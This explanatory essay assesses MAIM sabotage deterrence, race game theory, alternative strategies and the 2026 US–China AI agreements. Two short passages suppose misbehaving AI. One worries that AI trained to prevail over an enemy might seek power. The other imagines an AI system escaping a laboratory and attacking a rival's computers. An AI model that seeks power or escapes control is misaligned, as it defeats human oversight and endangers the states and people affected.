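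The nuclear comparison in "hair-trigger" is only partly right. In a nuclear crisis, a government that waits may lose its missiles in their silos, so the fear of an attack is a reason to attack. Bombing a rival's data centres would not destroy the missiles, aircraft or hackers that the rival could use to retaliate, so a state would gain little by striking first merely because it feared a strike. The pressure to act would come from the rival's research, and even in the fastest forecasts of a recursion, a government would have days rather than minutes to respond. Secret access to a rival's computers is an exception because the rival might discover it at any time, and a government that expected to lose its access soon would be tempted to use it.

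Mazarr also objects that MAIM relies on attacking first, whereas he thinks nuclear peace rested on the secure ability to retaliate. Both superpowers considered first-strike weapons and plans, but he thinks their leaders always recognised that a large nuclear attack would be futile.

Nuclear retaliation would still be possible under MAIM, and fear of it might keep sabotage limited. The same fear might also encourage limited sabotage, if each government was confident that the other would not start a nuclear war over a data centre. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox.

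### How dangerous would a race be without threats?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would be dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think that MAIM's escalation ladder, together with dialogue and transparency, could reduce the danger.

Some writers who are less confident in MAIM also think any race would be dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race. They expect states to consider sabotage and military strikes if a rival seems about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not anyone has adopted a doctrine of deterrence.

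They also describe three ways in which AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Autonomous weapons might quickly disable command systems or nuclear weapons. A state might put its nuclear forces on higher alert if it merely believed that a rival could find its hidden missiles and submarines. Armed forces that relied on AI to make decisions faster would have less time to notice a mistake or call the other side. A race would make these dangers harder to manage, because governments would have less time to negotiate.

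The claim that MAIM reduces the danger is weaker. The ladder helps only while its lower stages work, and developers may eventually use large numbers of AI systems to find and repair the flaws that hackers need. Even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had a severe effect. Governments could also use dialogue and transparency to calm a race without MAIM, so these are advantages of MAIM only if the threat is what persuades governments to accept them.

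Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe that going too far would bring sabotage or war, and that there may always be someone who "doesn't get the word". They conclude that both deterrence and a race raise the risk of escalation, but say they cannot determine which is worse.

MAIM could lower the yearly risk of war but raise the total risk by prolonging the dangerous period. As a hypothetical example, suppose a race carries a 5% risk of war each year and ends after four years. The total risk is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If MAIM lowers the yearly risk to 3% but slows progress so much that the dangerous period lasts ten years, the total is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. To match the race over those ten years, MAIM would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 2%.

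| Situation in the illustration | Yearly risk of war | Length | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5% | 4 years | 19% |
| Standoff | 3% | 10 years | 26% |
| Standoff that ends in a safe agreement | 3% | 5 years | 14% |

The standoff is safer than the race only if it leads to something better fairly soon. Hendrycks and colleagues hope it will lead to verified agreements. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it could last, because algorithms and chips will keep improving until developers no longer need huge data centres to surpass today's most advanced systems.

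Standing threats could also affect the risk of losing control of AI. A race might end after four years with nobody in control of the winning AI, while a standoff would give researchers more time to make AI safe. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that governments in a standoff would train AI to prevail over a powerful enemy, which might encourage it to seek power. They add that governments would train AI to serve national interests even without a standoff, so they cannot tell whether deterrence would make AI safer overall.

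### Is a race inevitable?

The comparison assumes that the alternative to threats is a race. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many of their models. In 2026, however, American leaders spoke as though a race was well under way.

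They model the choice as a game in which each country races or holds back. On the usual view, a country does best by racing whatever its rival does. They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 if both countries race, because haste makes accidents, misuse and war more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the loser might steal the winner's models or sabotage its work, so the winner might never dominate.

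| A country's choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back (both views) | 3 | 0 |
| Race (usual view) | 4 | 2 |
| Race (revised view) | 3 | 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the one that is best whatever the rival does. But on the revised numbers racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so even a slight suspicion that the rival will race would favour racing. They are unsure whether a country should race even against a rival that is certain to, because losing control of AI might be worse than losing the race.

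The revision makes racing easier to prevent. Let *p* be the chance that the rival races and *t* the penalty that a country expects if it races itself. On the usual view, holding back is better only if *t* is more than 1 + *p*, whereas on the revised view *t* only needs to be more than *p*. If *p* is 20%, the penalty needed falls from 1.2 to 0.2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum meant their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so this calculation takes them more literally than intended. Still, it suggests that a much milder threat than bombing might restrain a government that understood the dangers of a race.

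### Kreps on the danger of a long wait

Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. The problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI progress is especially ambiguous because it happens in code and private data centres, where there is nothing like a missile to count.

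Kreps would therefore prefer development to be fast and reasonably open. Rivals could monitor published test results and how much computing power and energy developers use. She thinks AGI could later help prevent wars by simulating how each side would react to a blockade or economic sanctions. Governments that used similar simulations might be less likely to misread one another.

Her chapter is not about MAIM, but it implies that a standoff would prolong the most dangerous period. Fear of sabotage would also give both sides a reason to conceal the evidence she wants them to share.

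Her historical example supports her argument less well. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other. But the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so the crises over Korea and Cuba came after both countries had the bomb. AGI's arrival might not end the uncertainty either.

Speed and openness may also be hard to combine. Kreps acknowledges that a country that reveals its progress could lose out to one that doesn't. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the collection, thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies to take less care over safety. He notes that developers had sometimes held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testing typically lasted from a few days to a few weeks. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while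 Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

### Has progress been gradual?

If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual and uneven, the uncertain period will not end in a single decisive moment. He adds that even a brilliant AI would have to wait for scientists to confirm its discoveries and for factories to make its products.

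In 2026, AI systems got better at well-defined research tasks, but no developer disclosed a system that set its own research agenda, which supports his point about unevenness.

The evidence about speed is less reassuring. Anthropic's and METR's estimates of how much AI was contributing to Anthropic's research are uncertain, but they suggest that small steps can follow one another quickly.

Small steps can also add up to a large lead. Suppose one country reaches each stage of AI development six months after the other. At the ordinary pace of research, it is half a year's progress behind. If AI doubles the pace in both countries, the same six months equals a year of ordinary progress, and at the tenfold pace that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, it equals five years. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a decisive advantage might depend on the size of this gap. A country at capability level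 30 might dominate one at level 15 even though no single level was decisive.

Mazarr also predicted early in 2026 that AI would soon begin to cause separate dangers, such as attacks on infrastructure by criminals or terrorists, before it produced any sudden shift in power between states. In September, CBS News reported that American researchers had used AI to expose a flaw in WeChat, a Chinese app with more than 800 million users. In November, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models. Both examples fit the prediction, but they do not rule out a sudden shift later.

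He recognises that beliefs matter as much as facts, and expects leaders to see that progress is gradual and to stay calm. President Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins suggests that some leaders may not.

### Mazarr's alternative to threats

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts, each meant to remove a reason for war:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.
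- Better intelligence would help them follow AI progress abroad and trace attacks and accidents to their source, so that they had to guess less.
- Continued investment would keep either from falling so far behind that it became desperate.
- Resilience would make an attack less useful. Governments would disperse, conceal and defend AI sites, protect infrastructure from hackers, and prepare the public to cope with disruption. They would also keep the means to retaliate.

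Mazarr admits there is too little trust for the promises to work alone. The plan to keep pace could also intensify a race, because it is stable only if both countries are content with rough equality. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to maintain their lead.

Two other parts of the plan conflict, because each government would try to learn as much as possible about its rival's AI while concealing its own. If both concealed their AI well, neither would get the intelligence that was supposed to reassure it.

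### When protection looks like a threat

MAIM and Resilient Equilibrium give opposite advice about data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their largest sites exposed, so that each can trust its ability to stop the other. Mazarr wants states to protect their sites, so that neither expects an attack to succeed. Either arrangement might be stable if both countries adopted it.

The danger arises if the two countries adopt different strategies. If the United States started burying its data centres while China relied on being able to disable them, Americans would see the work as defensive, but Chinese leaders would see that they would eventually be unable to stop an American bid for dominance. Construction would take years, during which China could still attack. The United States would be in the most danger during that period and safest after the work was finished.

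| Measure | Effect on a state that fears attack | Effect on a state that relies on being able to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening or burying data centres | Feels safer | Fears that its threat will soon be useless |
| Spreading work across many sites | Feels safer | Has to find and hit more targets |
| Letting inspectors in | Fears that they will help saboteurs | Feels safer, because it knows more |
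| Building far from cities | Fears that rivals will find it easier to attack | Has a less risky way to carry out its threat |
| Promising not to attack | Feels safer if it believes the promise | Gives up its means of control |

Governments could try to compromise by protecting electricity grids, hospitals and commercial data centres while leaving the largest training sites exposed. That would provide much of the resilience Mazarr wants without taking away the rival's leverage. But a protected commercial data centre might also be able to run a recursion, so the rival would still want to know what was happening inside.

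A country may also harden its sites for reasons unrelated to the balance between Washington and Beijing. The UAE is redesigning its AI campus because of Iranian attacks, but a third country that feared the change could not know whether defence was the only purpose.

### Limits that both sides accept

*Against racing to AGI* favours international agreements, which could range from compulsory safety tests to a joint decision not to build AGI. Verification would let each country check whether the others were complying, and enforcement would ensure that a country lost more by cheating than it gained. A careful developer would then no longer be at a disadvantage.

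As under MAIM, a country that raced would expect to suffer for it. But it would have accepted the rule against racing in advance, its rivals would have to obey the same rule, and the penalty could be economic sanctions instead of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that few people have proposed penalties strong enough to deter racing. If sanctions failed to stop a country that expected AI to make it dominant, the others would again have to decide whether to use force. Yudkowsky's proposal explicitly addressed this problem by including airstrikes.

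In the Kreps and colleagues collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a less ambitious proposal, in which leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for example by giving them distinct hardware or watermarks. Military and civilian AI are so similar that inspectors would otherwise have to look deeply into both, which would expose military and commercial secrets. Companies would join for access to government contracts and valuable markets. The cartel might calm fears about a rival's weapons, but it would not stop a recursion in a civilian laboratory.

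In comments to CBS News, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested "AI safety in parallel", which requires no bargain. Each country would keep advancing AI while reducing its dangers for its own security, whatever the other did. That could prevent accidents, but it would not reassure a country that feared domination.

### What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had announced no limits on how far either could develop it.

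Before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls this a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. It would not restrain AI development and has no means of verification or enforcement, so it is not arms control.

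The official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The Americans called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese called it the AI dialogue. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American title does not mean the talks are about systems far beyond human ability. The two countries also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

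On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

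Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would be broader than the understanding that President Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the meeting included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry said that AI should stay under human control but named no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

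The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). It is unclear whether it took place.

An incident channel could prevent a war caused by mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered the attack. The channel would be much less useful for detecting a recursion, because a government that had chosen to start one would have no reason to report it as an accident.

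Governments may not learn of accidents in time. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal body that tests AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides AI supervision among several agencies.

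On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times reported that Bessent presented these restrictions as compatible with the agreement on human control. Chinese leaders may find it harder to distinguish American efforts to prevent accidents from efforts to stay ahead.
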